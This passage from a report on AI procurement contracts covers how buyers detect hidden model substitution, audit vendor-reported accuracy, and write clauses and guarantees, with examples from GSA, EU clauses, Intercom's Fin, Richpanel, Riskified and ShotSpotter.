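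*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for model changes that a provider hides. For example, a provider might save money by quietly serving a quantized model, which stores its numbers with less precision. The tester must have the model's weights to run a genuine copy locally, which rules out closed models. For each prompt, the tester ranks the API's answer among answers from the local copy. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely over many prompts, so ranks that cluster at one end suggest a substitute. The requests have no distinctive pattern, so a provider can't easily spot them and route them to the genuine model. On quantized models, harmful retraining, hidden prompts and complete substitution, the test detected more than earlier methods did with the same limited number of requests.

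*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method without that requirement. It searches for "border inputs", prompts for which two possible next words are almost equally likely. A slight change to the model can noticeably shift those odds, so the tester only has to track how often each word comes back. The method performed about as well as ones that use some of the model's internal probabilities, and it cost a thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only the output. A customer could plausibly afford to run it every day.

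None of these tests measures accuracy, since a quantized model might sort claims as well as the original and an untouched model fails when the fleets arrive. A positive result is good evidence against a vendor that promised to keep a particular version. Otherwise, like a drift alarm, it is a reason to label more claims. A dishonest provider can also try to evade the tests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) analyses providers that recognise benchmark questions and treat them specially, or randomly mix answers from the genuine model with answers from a substitute to make the substitution harder to detect.

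### Checking the vendor's arithmetic

The easiest check is to count the claims. The insurer knows it sent 20,000, so if the vendor's report covers 19,494, the insurer can ask for a list of the other 506, with the reason for each exclusion and the date the vendor decided it.

The insurer can then have reviewers check ten of the excluded claims, drawn at random. If the vendor had chosen exclusions without regard to the model's answers, the model would be wrong on only about one in five of them, even if they were all complex claims. The chance of all ten being wrong would be about one in ten million. At half an hour per claim, the check takes five hours. It works only if the vendor has kept an honest record of its exclusions or the insurer has kept its own list of claims.

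A vendor that labels its own answers needs a different check. To get from 92.6% to 95% without excluding any answers, it would have to mark 480 wrong answers as right, which is 2.5% of the 19,000 it would report as correct. If the insurer relabels 120 of those 19,000 at random, it has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 480. This takes 60 hours, compared with 440 to prove a shortfall of this size from scratch. Honest reviewers also make mistakes, so a single disputed label should lead to a larger check before anyone makes an allegation.

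A random audit of live claims costs more but gives stronger evidence, because it measures accuracy on the model's current work. Auditing 400 claims a month with two reviewers on each, as in the breach rule above, takes about 400 hours. The insurer should draw the sample from its own record of claims sent, because a sample from the vendor's log would miss any claim the log leaves out.

### A private test set, and how it wears out

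The insurer can also keep a set of labelled claims that the vendor has never seen and test the model on it whenever the model changes. Labelling 2,000 claims takes about 1,000 hours, but each test after that takes little work. Like any fixed test set, it can't measure accuracy on new kinds of claim, but it works very well for comparing two versions of a model because both are tested on the same claims.

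Suppose that, on the same 2,000 claims, an update makes 30 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right, which lowers the score by one point. If the update made no overall difference, each changed answer would be equally likely to go either way, and 30 or more of the 40 would get worse about once in a thousand times. Separate random samples of 2,000 claims from before and after the update couldn't establish a one-point fall, because chance alone typically moves the difference by about 0.7 points.

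Reusing the test set gradually makes it less reliable. If a vendor's model is really 94.5% accurate, one version has about an 18% chance of scoring 95% or more on the 2,000 claims by luck. If the vendor can submit twenty such versions and keep the best, the chance that at least one passes is about 98%, assuming their errors are unrelated. Versions of one model share many errors, so the real chance would be lower, but it still grows with every attempt. Even if nobody cheats, the insurer ends up buying the version that was luckiest on the test.

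The insurer can slow this down by telling the vendor only "pass" or "fail", limiting the number of attempts, and replacing perhaps a quarter of the claims each year, which takes 250 hours. It also loses some secrecy the first time it uses the set to test a hosted model, because it has to send the vendor the claim files, and the vendor could then label them itself and train on them. Mixing the test claims into ordinary traffic makes them harder to recognise, but the insurer would have to give them fresh dates and policy numbers and make sure that none triggers a payment.

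### Fixed versions and the live service

In version pinning, the vendor agrees to keep serving one dated version of its model, so the vendor can no longer choose when the model changes. Pinning also preserves the model's faults, and a pinned model can't learn the insurer's new water-damage rule. Pinning usually covers the model's weights but not the software around them, so the contract should also keep the instructions and settings unchanged.

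A customer can stay on a pinned model version only as long as the supplier keeps it running. Zava (2026) describes a recent case in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told developers that a dated version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November, 61 days later. OpenAI had scheduled the shutdown of its Evals testing tools for the same day, so a customer who relied on those tools would have had to rebuild its tests while changing models. Zava argues that a customer can't tell from a retirement notice whether the replacement works on its own cases, so it needs a period when it can run both models.

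Zava also advises testing the production system as set up for the business, since a demonstration on a separate connection may behave differently. The insurer would therefore send test claims through the same connection as real ones, which mostly requires care and a few extra usage fees.

### Outside measurers and attested hardware

An outside firm can draw the sample, label it and calculate the result. This removes the conflict of interest only if both parties choose the firm and neither can replace it alone. The firm also needs the claim files, which contain people's medical and financial details. If it draws the sample from the vendor's log, the sample will be missing anything the vendor left out. Labelling 400 claims a month takes as many hours as before, and the firm charges a fee on top.

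Cryptography can verify which model ran. At signing, the vendor can give the insurer a hash of the model file, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file does. This takes almost no effort, but someone must later get access to the file in use to check it against the hash. A zero-knowledge proof lets a vendor prove that a given answer came from the fingerprinted model without revealing the model. For large models, producing such a proof still takes far more computing than producing the answer.

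Hardware is the more practical route, and *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* suggests it as a way for providers to prove which model they serve. Some processors have a sealed area that the machine's operator can't inspect. When software loads there, the chip computes the software's fingerprint and signs it with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The insurer then compares the signed fingerprint with the agreed one. This process is called attestation. The same sealed area could run an evaluation. The vendor loads its model, the insurer loads its private test claims, and only the score comes out, so neither side sees what the other loaded.

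This would largely solve the problem of test claims leaking to the vendor. But the insurer must trust the chip's manufacturer, the vendor must be willing to run on such hardware, and someone has to confirm that live claims go to the attested machine. Attestation also can't show that the model is right. In the fleet month, the fingerprint would match even though accuracy was 92.6%.

### What the US government asks for

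The General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the US government's buying, has put several of these checks into a standard contract clause, GSAR 552.239-7001. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a class deviation, which works as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It covers purchases in which a large language model is a material feature and handles government data, so it would not cover a claims sorter built without one. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley, explains that the clause overrides conflicting terms of service.

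The table sets out the duties that bear on quality, as Will and Zava describe them.

| Duty of the contractor | Time limit | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Report a material change that degrades performance or truthfulness, increases bias or weakens safeguards | 7 calendar days after identifying it | Firm |
| Provide a successor model alongside the old one | At least 30 days for a major version, 15 for a minor one | "Reasonable efforts" |
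| Pass on a third party's notice that it is retiring a model | 5 business days after receiving it | Firm |
| Provide the successor in that case | As soon as it is available | "Best efforts" |
| Provide tools for the government to run its own benchmarks on the production system | None | "Best efforts" |
| Design and train the model to prioritise accuracy | None | "Reasonable efforts" |

The government may also run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government", and may suspend use of the model at any time.

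The clause sets no accuracy figure. A contractor whose model fell from 95.3% to 92.6% would break its accuracy duty only if it had failed to make reasonable efforts, so the government would have to argue about the contractor's conduct instead of its results. American courts don't consistently treat "best efforts" as stricter than "reasonable efforts". The right to suspend is stronger, since the government doesn't have to prove anything first. Suspension stops further harm but doesn't compensate for harm already done.

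The seven-day notice period also has a weakness: it starts when the contractor identifies the change, so a contractor that doesn't look has nothing to report. Even prompt detection can leave the buyer exposed. Suppose the claims vendor had immediately noticed the faulty update that cut accuracy on complex claims to 38%, and the mix of claims was the same as at signing. The insurer could still have received about 290 extra errors before the notice was due. This makes the government's right to test the production system more important, since that right doesn't depend on what the contractor chooses to look for.

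### How the clause changed

GSA's first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (March 2026), applied to contracts for AI capabilities in general, while the final clause applies only to language models. The draft would have required contractors to notify the government before a material change and to provide access to successor models, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). The final clause replaced advance notice with notice after the change, which was probably the biggest loss for a buyer who cares about accuracy.

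A second draft followed on 17 June. It would have let the government run unannounced assessments using undisclosed benchmarks (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). It also required the government to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before terminating for cause, and it capped what a contractor would owe for decommissioning the system (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). The final clause sets that cap at 25% of the affected order. It also widens the right to suspend, which under the June draft lasted only until the contractor had dealt with the performance problems.

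Industry objected to much of this. ACT asked GSA to disclose its benchmarks at signing and to soften the absolute wording on material changes (*Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology*, 2026). BSA, which represents software companies, warned that the June draft would limit federal access to advanced AI. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, wanted the rules phased in and thought some of them were unworkable for developers of open-weight models. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the critics. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the clause entirely.

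Many of the complaints concerned a requirement to follow "unbiased AI principles", which GSA mostly replaced with the reasonable-efforts duty on accuracy. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, quoted by Will (2026) in *'Hallelujah'*, thinks an administration with a political agenda could still read the new wording broadly. An accuracy duty without a metric allows such a reading, and it also lets a contractor claim it made reasonable efforts.

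ACT's request about benchmarks is harder to settle, because a vendor can't price a promise without knowing how the buyer will measure accuracy, but it can tune a model to benchmarks it has seen. The two sides could agree on the metric, the kinds of case and the scoring rules at signing, while the actual test cases stay hidden from the vendor.

### The European model clauses

The European Union's model contractual clauses for public buyers of AI first appeared in 2023 and were updated in March 2025. Public bodies can choose whether to use them. There is a full set for high-risk systems and a lighter set for others. The high-risk set, which follows the EU's AI Act, requires the supplier to ensure an appropriate level of accuracy and consistent performance over the system's life. The parties record the accuracy levels and metrics in an annex. The supplier must also cooperate with audits by the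 public body or someone acting for it.

The European clauses include a space for an accuracy figure, which GSA's clause does not, though the parties have to fill it in. They are weaker on remedies because they leave payment, acceptance and liability to the rest of the contract. A buyer could record "95%" in the annex and still have no agreed consequence if the system achieves only 92.6%. They are also weaker on testing a successor model. GSA's clause gives more detail on access to the live system and the overlap between old and new models.

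The insurer could borrow from both and make the borrowed duties firm. Four more clauses would close most of the gaps in its breach rule:

9. The Vendor shall give 30 days' written notice before changing the model, its instructions or its settings. During that time the Insurer may run the old and new versions on its own test claims through the live service.
10. If a supplier of the Vendor changes or retires a model, the Vendor shall pass on the supplier's notice within two working days of receiving it. The Vendor remains responsible for accuracy under clause 1.
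11. The parties shall decide whether a claim is a Covered Claim from the claim file alone. Neither party may exclude a claim after the model has answered it.
12. The Insurer's record of claims sent determines how many claims the month contains. Each month the Vendor shall list every claim missing from its own log and give the reason.

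## Guarantees on customer-service agents and fraud screening

The insurer needs reviewers, audits and hidden test claims because a log doesn't show whether the model sorted a claim correctly. Sellers of AI in two other markets avoid most of that work by promising an outcome the parties can count. Sellers of customer-service agents, programs that answer shoppers' questions by chat or email, promise that a certain share of conversations will end without help from staff. Sellers of fraud screening promise to pay for any order they approve that turns out to be fraudulent.

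An outcome that is easy to count can differ from a correct answer. If the claims vendor counted every unchallenged decision as correct, that count would include most of the padded repair bills the insurer had already paid. How well this method catches errors depends on how much reason people have to complain. Shoppers with an unanswered question have some reason to come back, and people charged for goods they never ordered have a strong one.

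### Richpanel's 50% promise

Richpanel publishes unusually complete terms for its *50% Resolution Guarantee*. The company promises each new paying customer that its AI agents will resolve at least 50% of eligible conversations within 30 calendar days of launch. Both sides confirm the launch date in writing, and the 30 days include holidays and quiet periods.

A conversation counts as resolved if the AI agent closes it, no member of staff steps in, and the shopper doesn't reopen it within 72 hours. The label therefore arrives only three days after the conversation ends. But a shopper may not reopen a conversation even if the problem remains. If a shopper asks about a missing parcel in three separate chats, gets a useless answer each time and gives up, all three chats could count as resolved.

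Richpanel's guarantee covers conversations in the languages, channels and procedures that the parties agreed on at launch. It excludes fraud reviews, legal escalations and regulatory disputes if the customer's policy requires a person to handle them. It also excludes spam, conversations affected by another company's outage, and periods when the customer had instructed the AI to hand over to a person. Both sides can easily check most of these facts. Whether a conversation fell outside the agreed procedures is more open to argument, and Richpanel commits to providing a breakdown of eligible and excluded conversations only after the customer makes a claim, when it already knows which ones failed. If an agent resolved 900 of 2,000 conversations, the rate would be 45%, but ruling 200 of the failures ineligible would raise it to 50%.

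Richpanel calculates the rate from its own analytics and gives customers both totals on request. It counts every eligible conversation, so the parties don't need a sample or a statistical test. A customer can compare the total with its own records and should ask for the list of exclusions before the 30 days end.

The customer must also supply the information and access that Richpanel requests during setup, and it loses the guarantee if it materially changes the agent's instructions, tools or permissions without written agreement. The limit on changes makes it easier to tell who caused a decline, but a shop that needs to change its returns policy in the second week has to get Richpanel's consent first. Richpanel can also refuse to pay if it shows, in good faith, that something the customer did was a major reason for the low rate.

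If the rate is below 50%, the customer can choose a credit or a refund of the subscription fees for those 30 days. Taking the refund ends the subscription. The customer has no other remedy for a missed rate, and neither option covers setup fees or add-ons. The customer has 15 business days after the window closes to claim, which is plenty of time because the last labels arrive within days. Richpanel then has ten business days to produce its calculation. The parties have another 15 to settle any disagreement about eligibility before they turn to the dispute procedure in their main contract.

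The guarantee's main weakness is that each customer gets it only once, for 30 days. A shop that launches in September has no protection when Christmas returns arrive in January. The guarantee works more like an acceptance test than a service-level commitment, and it leaves nearly all the risk of drift with the customer.

### Fin's million-dollar guarantee

Intercom, which makes customer-service software, sells an AI agent called Fin. *The Fin Million Dollar Guarantee* describes two offers. Under the first, Intercom refunds any new customer who is dissatisfied within 90 days. Under the second, the Fin Guarantee Success Program, it pays $1 million to a customer that does not reach a resolution rate of 65%. The program is open by application to customers in North America and Europe with more than 250,000 conversations a month.

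The refund is simpler than any other guarantee described so far because the buyer decides whether the service was good enough. The parties don't need a metric, labels or a measurer. Intercom's *Fin Guarantee* (2025) requires at least 250 paid conversations and limits the refund to what the customer spent on Fin, up to $1 million. At the list price of $0.99 per resolution, a customer would need more than a million resolutions in 90 days to reach the cap. Intercom advertises the refund as "no questions asked" but reserves the right to reject requests made in bad faith. The refund right ends after 90 days, so it doesn't cover later drift.

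The Success Program offers a much larger remedy. At the list price, a customer with 250,000 conversations a month and a 65% resolution rate would pay about $161,000 a month, so $1 million is more than six months of fees. Large customers may well negotiate a lower price, in which case it would cover even more months. But the payment is all or nothing. If the parties measured the rate over one such month, the difference between 64.9% and 65% would be 250 conversations, each worth $4,000 on average, so both sides would have a strong reason to dispute borderline cases.

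The Fin Guarantee sets a threshold of 65% of conversations resolved, which is also the rate that people achieve, according to company studies cited in Intercom's *What is the Fin Guarantee?* Fin's average rate is now 76%, up from 30% at launch and 11 points above the threshold. Anthropic, whose Claude models powered Fin, earlier put the average at 51%, when promising 65% would have been bold. Rates vary by customer, however, and Lightspeed, which Intercom quotes on its guarantee page, reports that Fin resolves "up to 65%" of conversations.

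An 11-point margin also allows a lot of drift before the buyer has any remedy. Suppose Fin resolves 90% of simple questions and 40% of complex ones, and 28% of a customer's questions are complex. The overall rate is 76%. It would fall below 65% only if more than half the questions were complex, and by then the customer's staff would be handling more than 35% of conversations, up from 24%.

Intercom's public description of the program gives no measurement window, list of excluded conversations or rule for deciding a breach, so a buyer needs to settle those in its own contract. The contract should also state whether the resolution rate is a share of all conversations or only of those Fin took part in. If Fin took part in 200,000 of 250,000 conversations and resolved 65% of the 200,000, it resolved only 52% of the total.

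### When silence counts as a resolution

Both the fee and the guarantee depend on what Intercom calls a resolution. *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, an Intercom help article by Sher, describes two kinds. In a confirmed resolution, the end customer replies to Fin's last answer with something like "that helped". In an assumed resolution, the end customer leaves without asking for more help.

Intercom doesn't count a conversation as resolved if Fin only replies to a greeting, or if Fin asks a clarifying question that the end customer never answers. If the end customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom deducts the resolution, even in a later billing period. This is a form of settlement after labels mature, without a 72-hour limit like Richpanel's.

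Other rules favour Intercom. If an end customer is frustrated by an answer and leaves, the conversation counts as an assumed resolution unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person. If a member of staff joins after Fin has answered, and the end customer hasn't asked for more help, the conversation still counts as resolved by Fin. Intercom also marks a conversation as resolved, and charges for it, when an end customer explicitly asks for a person but stops replying while Fin collects information that the buyer has set it to request before handing over.

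Intercom earns a fee for each resolution it counts, and each one also raises the rate it has guaranteed, so both give it a reason to count more. Counting handovers as failures also tempts any vendor to make it harder to reach a person. The count doesn't distinguish end customers who can't find a way to ask for help from those who don't need any.

### Customers' objections and Intercom's answers

Some buyers have checked the count themselves. On Intercom's forum, bosbeest (2025) reported in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* that Fin had taken part in 40 support tickets over four weeks. Intercom marked 16 (40%) as resolved, but bosbeest judged that Fin hadn't solved nine of them, which leaves seven, or 17.5% (the post says 12.5%). bosbeest wanted Intercom to stop assuming a resolution when staff reply after Fin, or at least to let buyers correct the record by hand.

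Intercom had announced something similar at an event on 21 May 2025, telling customers that a reply from staff after Fin's answer would cancel the resolution and the charge. Intercom staff then wrote on the forum that this was wrong and that only a request for further help from the end customer cancels the charge. They apologised and said Intercom was considering changes to how it measures resolutions. The current help article still has the rule that bosbeest objected to.

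bosbeest suspected that Intercom had feared abuse, which is a reasonable fear. If any reply from staff cancelled the charge, a buyer could send "Anything else?" after every good answer and pay nothing. A fairer rule would cancel the resolution only if the reply dealt with the same question, but somebody would have to read the conversations to apply it.

A second objection, raised by evidueMaker (2026) in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, is that someone who reads Fin's answer and emails or phones three days later starts a new conversation, so Intercom never deducts the original resolution. Nobody who replied had measured how often this happens. One user, with about 2,000 conversations a month, had audited Fin and typically found only a handful of false resolutions, mostly involving people who ignored or disliked a correct answer. Another occasionally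 saw Fin "resolve" a conversation while the person was clearly struggling, and blamed the buyer's configuration.

These reports are hard to reconcile. Sixteen tickets is a very small sample, and several people in the later discussion, including evidueMaker, were building or selling audit tools. The share of false resolutions matters to the guarantee because a reported rate of 76% falls below 65% if more than about one in seven resolutions are false. A handful of false resolutions in 2,000 conversations would make no difference, but a share like bosbeest's would bring the true rate down to about 33%.

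Each buyer can find its own number, because it holds the email and phone records that Intercom can't see. One user in the discussion described how:

1. Export the resolved conversations, with the time of each resolution and the person's email address or customer number.
2. Export contacts from every other channel and put the addresses and phone numbers in one format.
3. Flag anyone who got in touch again within 72 hours of a resolution, then repeat the search with seven days.
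4. Read a sample of the flagged cases to separate repeat questions from new ones.

This finds people who came back but misses those who gave up. To find those, the buyer has to read a random sample of resolved conversations that had no follow-up. Another user noted that Fin can now issue refunds and cancel subscriptions, so a person may leave happy after reading that a refund is on its way when none was made. The buyer can catch this by comparing the conversations with its payment records.

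Fini (2025), another vendor, refunds 90 days' fees if its agent resolves fewer than 90% of eligible queries, if customer satisfaction doesn't beat that of human agents, or if the average first response takes more than 30 seconds. The satisfaction test can catch useless answers that a resolution count misses. The comparison with human agents isn't fair, though, because they receive the fraud reviews and legal complaints that Fini excludes, and people with harder problems are probably less satisfied whoever helps them. Fini also requires at least 100,000 AI-handled interactions for statistical validity, which is far more than necessary, since at a 90% rate even 1,000 would give a standard error of less than one percentage point.

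### Paying for each fraud that gets through

When a cardholder disputes a payment to an online shop and the cardholder's bank agrees, the bank takes the money back from the shop, which may already have sent the goods. This reversal is called a chargeback. A company that screens orders for fraud can offer a chargeback guarantee, under which it pays the shop for any order it approved that later results in a chargeback for fraud.

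Riskified describes one of these guarantees in its annual report for 2025 (*Form 20-F*). Its models approve or decline each order immediately. The shop pays Riskified a percentage of the value of approved orders and nothing for declined ones. If an approved order leads to an eligible chargeback, Riskified reimburses the full amount, usually as a credit on a later invoice.

This design avoids several difficulties of the claims contract. Riskified pays for each error separately, so the parties don't have to estimate an error rate or decide whether it crossed a threshold. A single label is enough to trigger a payment, so they don't have to wait for a whole month's orders to mature. The payment also grows with the loss, because a fraud on a $2,000 order costs Riskified ten times as much as one on a $200 order.

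The labels come from cardholders and their banks, which work for neither the shop nor the screening vendor, but they take time to arrive. Riskified reports that more than 90% of chargebacks occur within 90 days of the order. Shops can generally claim for up to six months after an order is approved, and they bear the loss from disputes that arrive later. They must usually report a chargeback within five days of learning about it. The six-month limit fits the label delay far better than the 30 days in a typical uptime agreement.

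An outside label can still be wrong. In friendly fraud, a person who did place the order disputes it anyway, perhaps to avoid returning the goods. Riskified says that this is often hard to distinguish from real fraud and that it may have to pay for it. In 2025, Riskified recovered $32.9 million by contesting chargebacks, which left a chargeback expense of $143.2 million. It therefore recovered roughly 19% of the expense it would otherwise have had, a high share for a label that is supposed to settle who was right. Some of the disputes it lost were probably friendly fraud too.

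### What the guarantee costs and who pays for new fraud

Riskified, which guarantees its model's decisions, reviewed orders worth $155.1 billion in 2025 and earned $344.6 million in revenue, or about 22 cents for every $100 reviewed. Chargebacks cost it about 9 of those 22 cents. They equaled 42% of the amount it billed, up from 40% in 2024. Each fraudulent order it approves costs Riskified about as much as it earns on 450 orders of the same size.

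The risk is large compared with the company. At the end of 2025, Riskified had $60.8 billion in outstanding guarantees, of which it has historically paid about 0.1%. If that share doubled and prices stayed the same, the extra cost would consume about four-fifths of its annual gross profit. Riskified in effect insures its own model, and it relies on spreading the risk over hundreds of shops and millions of orders, with an average order value below $200.

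Riskified's investors, unlike most buyers of AI, can therefore read about drift in a financial statement. The company writes that its models have at times been less accurate than it expected, and lists new fraud methods, including fraud committed with generative AI, among the possible reasons. When it takes on large shops in a new industry or region, chargebacks sometimes rise for several quarters while the models adapt. It attributes the 2025 increase from 40% to 42%, or about $7 million, mainly to new shops. It also warns that it has not tested its models extensively in a recession.

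Purchases by AI agents are another new kind of input. Riskified warns that changes in how people shop could remove data its models rely on. In November 2026 Shopify, which runs online shops for merchants, began giving them more evidence to contest chargebacks on orders placed by agents, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Gives Merchants Proof to Fight Agentic Order Chargebacks* (2026).

Labels take weeks or months to arrive, so Riskified has to react to new patterns without them. It runs separate models that look for unusual activity, and staff review its exposure at least daily. When a chargeback arrives, Riskified can immediately decline similar orders. It also lowers a shop's approval rate in real time when incoming orders look riskier. Declining more orders limits Riskified's losses but costs the shop some sales.

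### Declining the hard orders

A vendor that pays only for approved frauds can avoid all payments by declining every order. A realistic vendor would decline only some extra orders. Suppose a shop receives 10,000 orders of $100 each, of which 100 are fraudulent. The vendor approves 9,500, including ten frauds, and pays the shop $1,000. Then fraudsters find a new method, and 30 frauds would get through at the same approval rate. The vendor could keep approving 9,500 orders and pay $3,000, or it could tighten its rules, approve only 9,200 and still pay $1,000.

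If the vendor tightens its screening and declines 300 more orders, it saves $2,000 and loses about $66 in fees, assuming it charges 0.22%. But 280 of those orders are good, so the shop loses $5,600 if it makes a $20 profit on each. The shop also can't easily prove its loss, because declined orders are never labeled as good or fraudulent.

Riskified argues that its percentage fee gives it a reason to approve as many orders as it safely can, but the fee is a weak incentive by itself. On a $100 order with a 1% chance of fraud, the vendor would earn 22 cents and expect to pay out $1, so it would want to decline the order. A shop that made $20 on a good order and lost $80 of goods on a fraudulent one would expect to gain $19, so it would want to accept the order.

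Riskified's second promise, a minimum approval rate, is the stronger protection. Riskified agrees on the minimum with each shop that uses the guarantee, and it is typically higher than the rate the shop previously achieved by itself. The approval rate is the value of approved orders divided by the value of all reviewed orders, so the shop can calculate it from its own records without knowing which orders were fraudulent. If Riskified misses the minimum, the shop generally gets a credit on its invoice. The shop can also see every decision and override a decline, but it then carries the risk of that order.

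The two promises work only together, because a vendor could meet a minimum approval rate alone by approving everything, and a chargeback guarantee alone by declining everything. Accuracy and coverage are paired in a similar way for a system that may refuse to answer, but here the vendor pays for each error instead of meeting an accuracy threshold. In the example, a 95% minimum would stop the vendor from cutting approvals to 92% unless it preferred to pay the credit, so the size of the credit matters as much as the minimum.

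A fixed minimum approval rate can force a vendor to approve fraudulent orders during an attack. If 8% of the shop's orders were suddenly fraudulent, a vendor required to approve 95% of orders would let through at least 300 frauds out of 10,000 orders, even with a perfect model. A vendor will want an exception for attacks. The shop should tie that exception to something both sides can count, such as a jump in confirmed chargebacks, because a vendor that could declare an attack from its own risk scores could suspend the minimum at will.

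Buyers can also select hard cases. A shop could approve its regular customers itself and send only suspicious orders for screening. Riskified accounts for this in its price, which depends partly on the share of orders the shop submits, along with the shop's industry and fraud history and the promised approval rate.

### The two markets side by side

The table sets out the seven elements of a guarantee for Richpanel, Intercom's Success Program and Riskified.

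| Element | Richpanel | Fin Success Program | Riskified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | Share of conversations closed without staff | Share of conversations resolved | Fraud chargebacks on approved orders, plus approval rate |
| Covered inputs | Channels, languages and procedures agreed at launch | High-volume customers that Intercom admits; exclusions unpublished | Approved orders for fraud, reviewed orders for the approval rate |
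| Labels | No reopening within 72 hours | Confirmation, or no request for more help | Disputes decided by the cardholder's bank |
| Threshold | 50% | 65% | None for fraud; a minimum approval rate for each shop |
| Measurer | Richpanel | Intercom's software marks each conversation | Banks for fraud; either party can count approvals |
| Time window | 30 days, once | Unpublished | About six months for each order |
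| Remedy | 30 days' subscription fees | $1 million | Value of the order; invoice credit for too few approvals |

The customer-service guarantees mostly avoid the problem of delayed results, because each conversation has a result within days and the vendor can count all of them. But the vendor still controls the measurement, since its software determines what counts as a resolution. The buyer bears most of the risk of drift, because Richpanel's window is short and Intercom's margin is wide. The buyer also bears the losses from wrong answers that nobody challenges and from shoppers who give up.

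The chargeback guarantee is much better on control, since neither party alone can decide that an order was fraudulent. Labels still arrive late, but six months of cover makes most of them usable. Riskified bears the cost of drift as long as it keeps approving orders, and the minimum approval rate limits how much of that cost it can pass back to the shop by declining more of them. The shop still bears the losses from good orders that Riskified declined, disputes that come too late for cover, and chargebacks that the contract excludes, such as those unrelated to fraud.

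Vendors in each market can also avoid hard cases in different ways. Handing a conversation to staff usually lowers the rate that a customer-service vendor has promised, so its chance to avoid hard cases comes earlier, when it agrees the procedures and exclusions or chooses which customers to accept. A fraud vendor can decline hard orders every day, so a shop needs the approval minimum.

The insurer could borrow the two promises from fraud screening. The vendor would pay for each padded bill it let through, and it would also have to approve at least, say, 88% of claims for immediate payment, compared with 89.3% in the signing month. But a driver whose car has been mended and a garage that has been overpaid have little reason to report a padded bill, unlike the owner of a stolen card. Most of the labels showing which bills were padded would have to come from the insurer's own audits. The insurer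 would gain money from every error those audits found, so the parties would still need the random sample and the jointly approved reviewers.

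## The accuracy standard in police gunshot-detection contracts

Police can't rely on complaints to reveal errors in gunshot detection, because a shot that hits nobody often goes unreported. SoundThinking sells ShotSpotter, a system of microphones on poles and rooftops that alerts police to gunfire. In its contracts, the company promises to detect at least 90% of certain kinds of gunfire. The system mostly met that standard in New York, but the city's auditor still advised the police not to renew the contract without a fuller evaluation.

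When the sensors pick up a suspected gunshot, software classifies the sound and an employee of the company reviews the recording, ideally in under a minute. The reviewer can overrule the software and dismisses most sounds as something other than gunfire. If the reviewer does not dismiss the sound, the police receive an alert with a location and the number of shots. The guarantee therefore covers the software and the reviewers together.

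### New York's 90% target

The New York City Police Department (NYPD) has more than 2,000 sensors covering about 90 square miles. When it renewed its contract in 2021 it added a service level, which the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* (2024) describes in detail. ShotSpotter must detect 90% of outdoor gunfire inside the coverage area and locate it within 25 metres. Guns with silencers don't count, nor do rounds of .25 calibre or smaller. The parties calculate the result for each borough every month:

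performance rate = alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + missed shootings + shootings dismissed as other noise).

If accuracy in a borough falls below 90% in at least two months of a quarter, the NYPD gets a credit equal to two weeks' fees for that borough. It can take the credit off the next annual invoice or put it towards more coverage, and it gets a refund if it doesn't renew.

In 2022 every borough except Manhattan met the target. SoundThinking blamed the noise, building density and type of construction in Harlem.

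| Manhattan, 2022 | Alerts | Missed or dismissed shootings | Rate | Months below 90% | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 314 | 65 | 82.8% | 3 | No; the target began in March |
| April to June | 427 | 54 | 88.8% | 2 | Yes |
| July to September | 394 | 54 | 87.9% | 2 | Yes |
| October to December | 383 | 40 | 90.5% | 1 | No |

The auditors confirmed that the NYPD had deducted both credits, a rare case of a buyer collecting on an accuracy guarantee. The two credits equaled four weeks' fees, about 8% of the annual cost of Manhattan's coverage, although accuracy there had been below 90% in 30 of the 41 months to December 2022. The rule also uses the raw monthly rate, so with about 144 counted incidents a month, the vendor of a system with a true accuracy of 91% would have a 20% to 25% chance of owing a credit each quarter through bad luck. By the first half of 2023, all five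 boroughs were above 90%.

### Thirteen per cent of alerts

The auditors then asked how many alerts the police had confirmed as shootings. They used the NYPD's tracking report, which records what officers found after each alert. An alert counts as confirmed if police recover a gun, casings or video, find a victim or an eyewitness, make an arrest, or have a 911 call reporting a shooting.

The review first covered July and September 2022, then added January to June 2023 after the share of confirmed alerts turned out to be low. Over the eight months, police confirmed 1,055 of 8,317 alerts, or 12.7%. The monthly share ranged from 8% in March 2023 (104 of 1,239) to 20% in July 2022 (161 of 788).

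In June 2023 police responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 (13%) as shootings, judged 47 (5%) unfounded, for example because the noise was firecrackers, and could not confirm the other 771 (82%). Officers spent about 427 hours on the 818 alerts that did not lead to a confirmed shooting, or about 36 twelve-hour shifts if only one officer went to each.

The auditors chose July 2022 because it had the lowest performance rate under the contract, yet it had the highest share of confirmed alerts. March 2023 had 57% more alerts and 35% fewer confirmed shootings than July 2022, and the performance rate exceeded 90% everywhere. Eight chosen months can't establish a trend, and SoundThinking had moved and replaced sensors in the meantime. Still, the contract's formula could reward a system that issues more alerts while confirmed shootings fall.

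### How a system can pass with few confirmed alerts

The contract's target resembles recall and the audit's figure resembles precision, so a detector that catches nearly every shot but also flags many firecrackers can meet the contract's target and still do badly in the audit. The contract's rate differs from true recall because it counts every alert, even a false one, as a detected shooting. The table combines the actual alerts from June 2023 with two invented counts of missed shootings and, for simplicity, calculates the rate for the whole city.

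| | Few misses | Many misses |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts sent | 940 | 940 |
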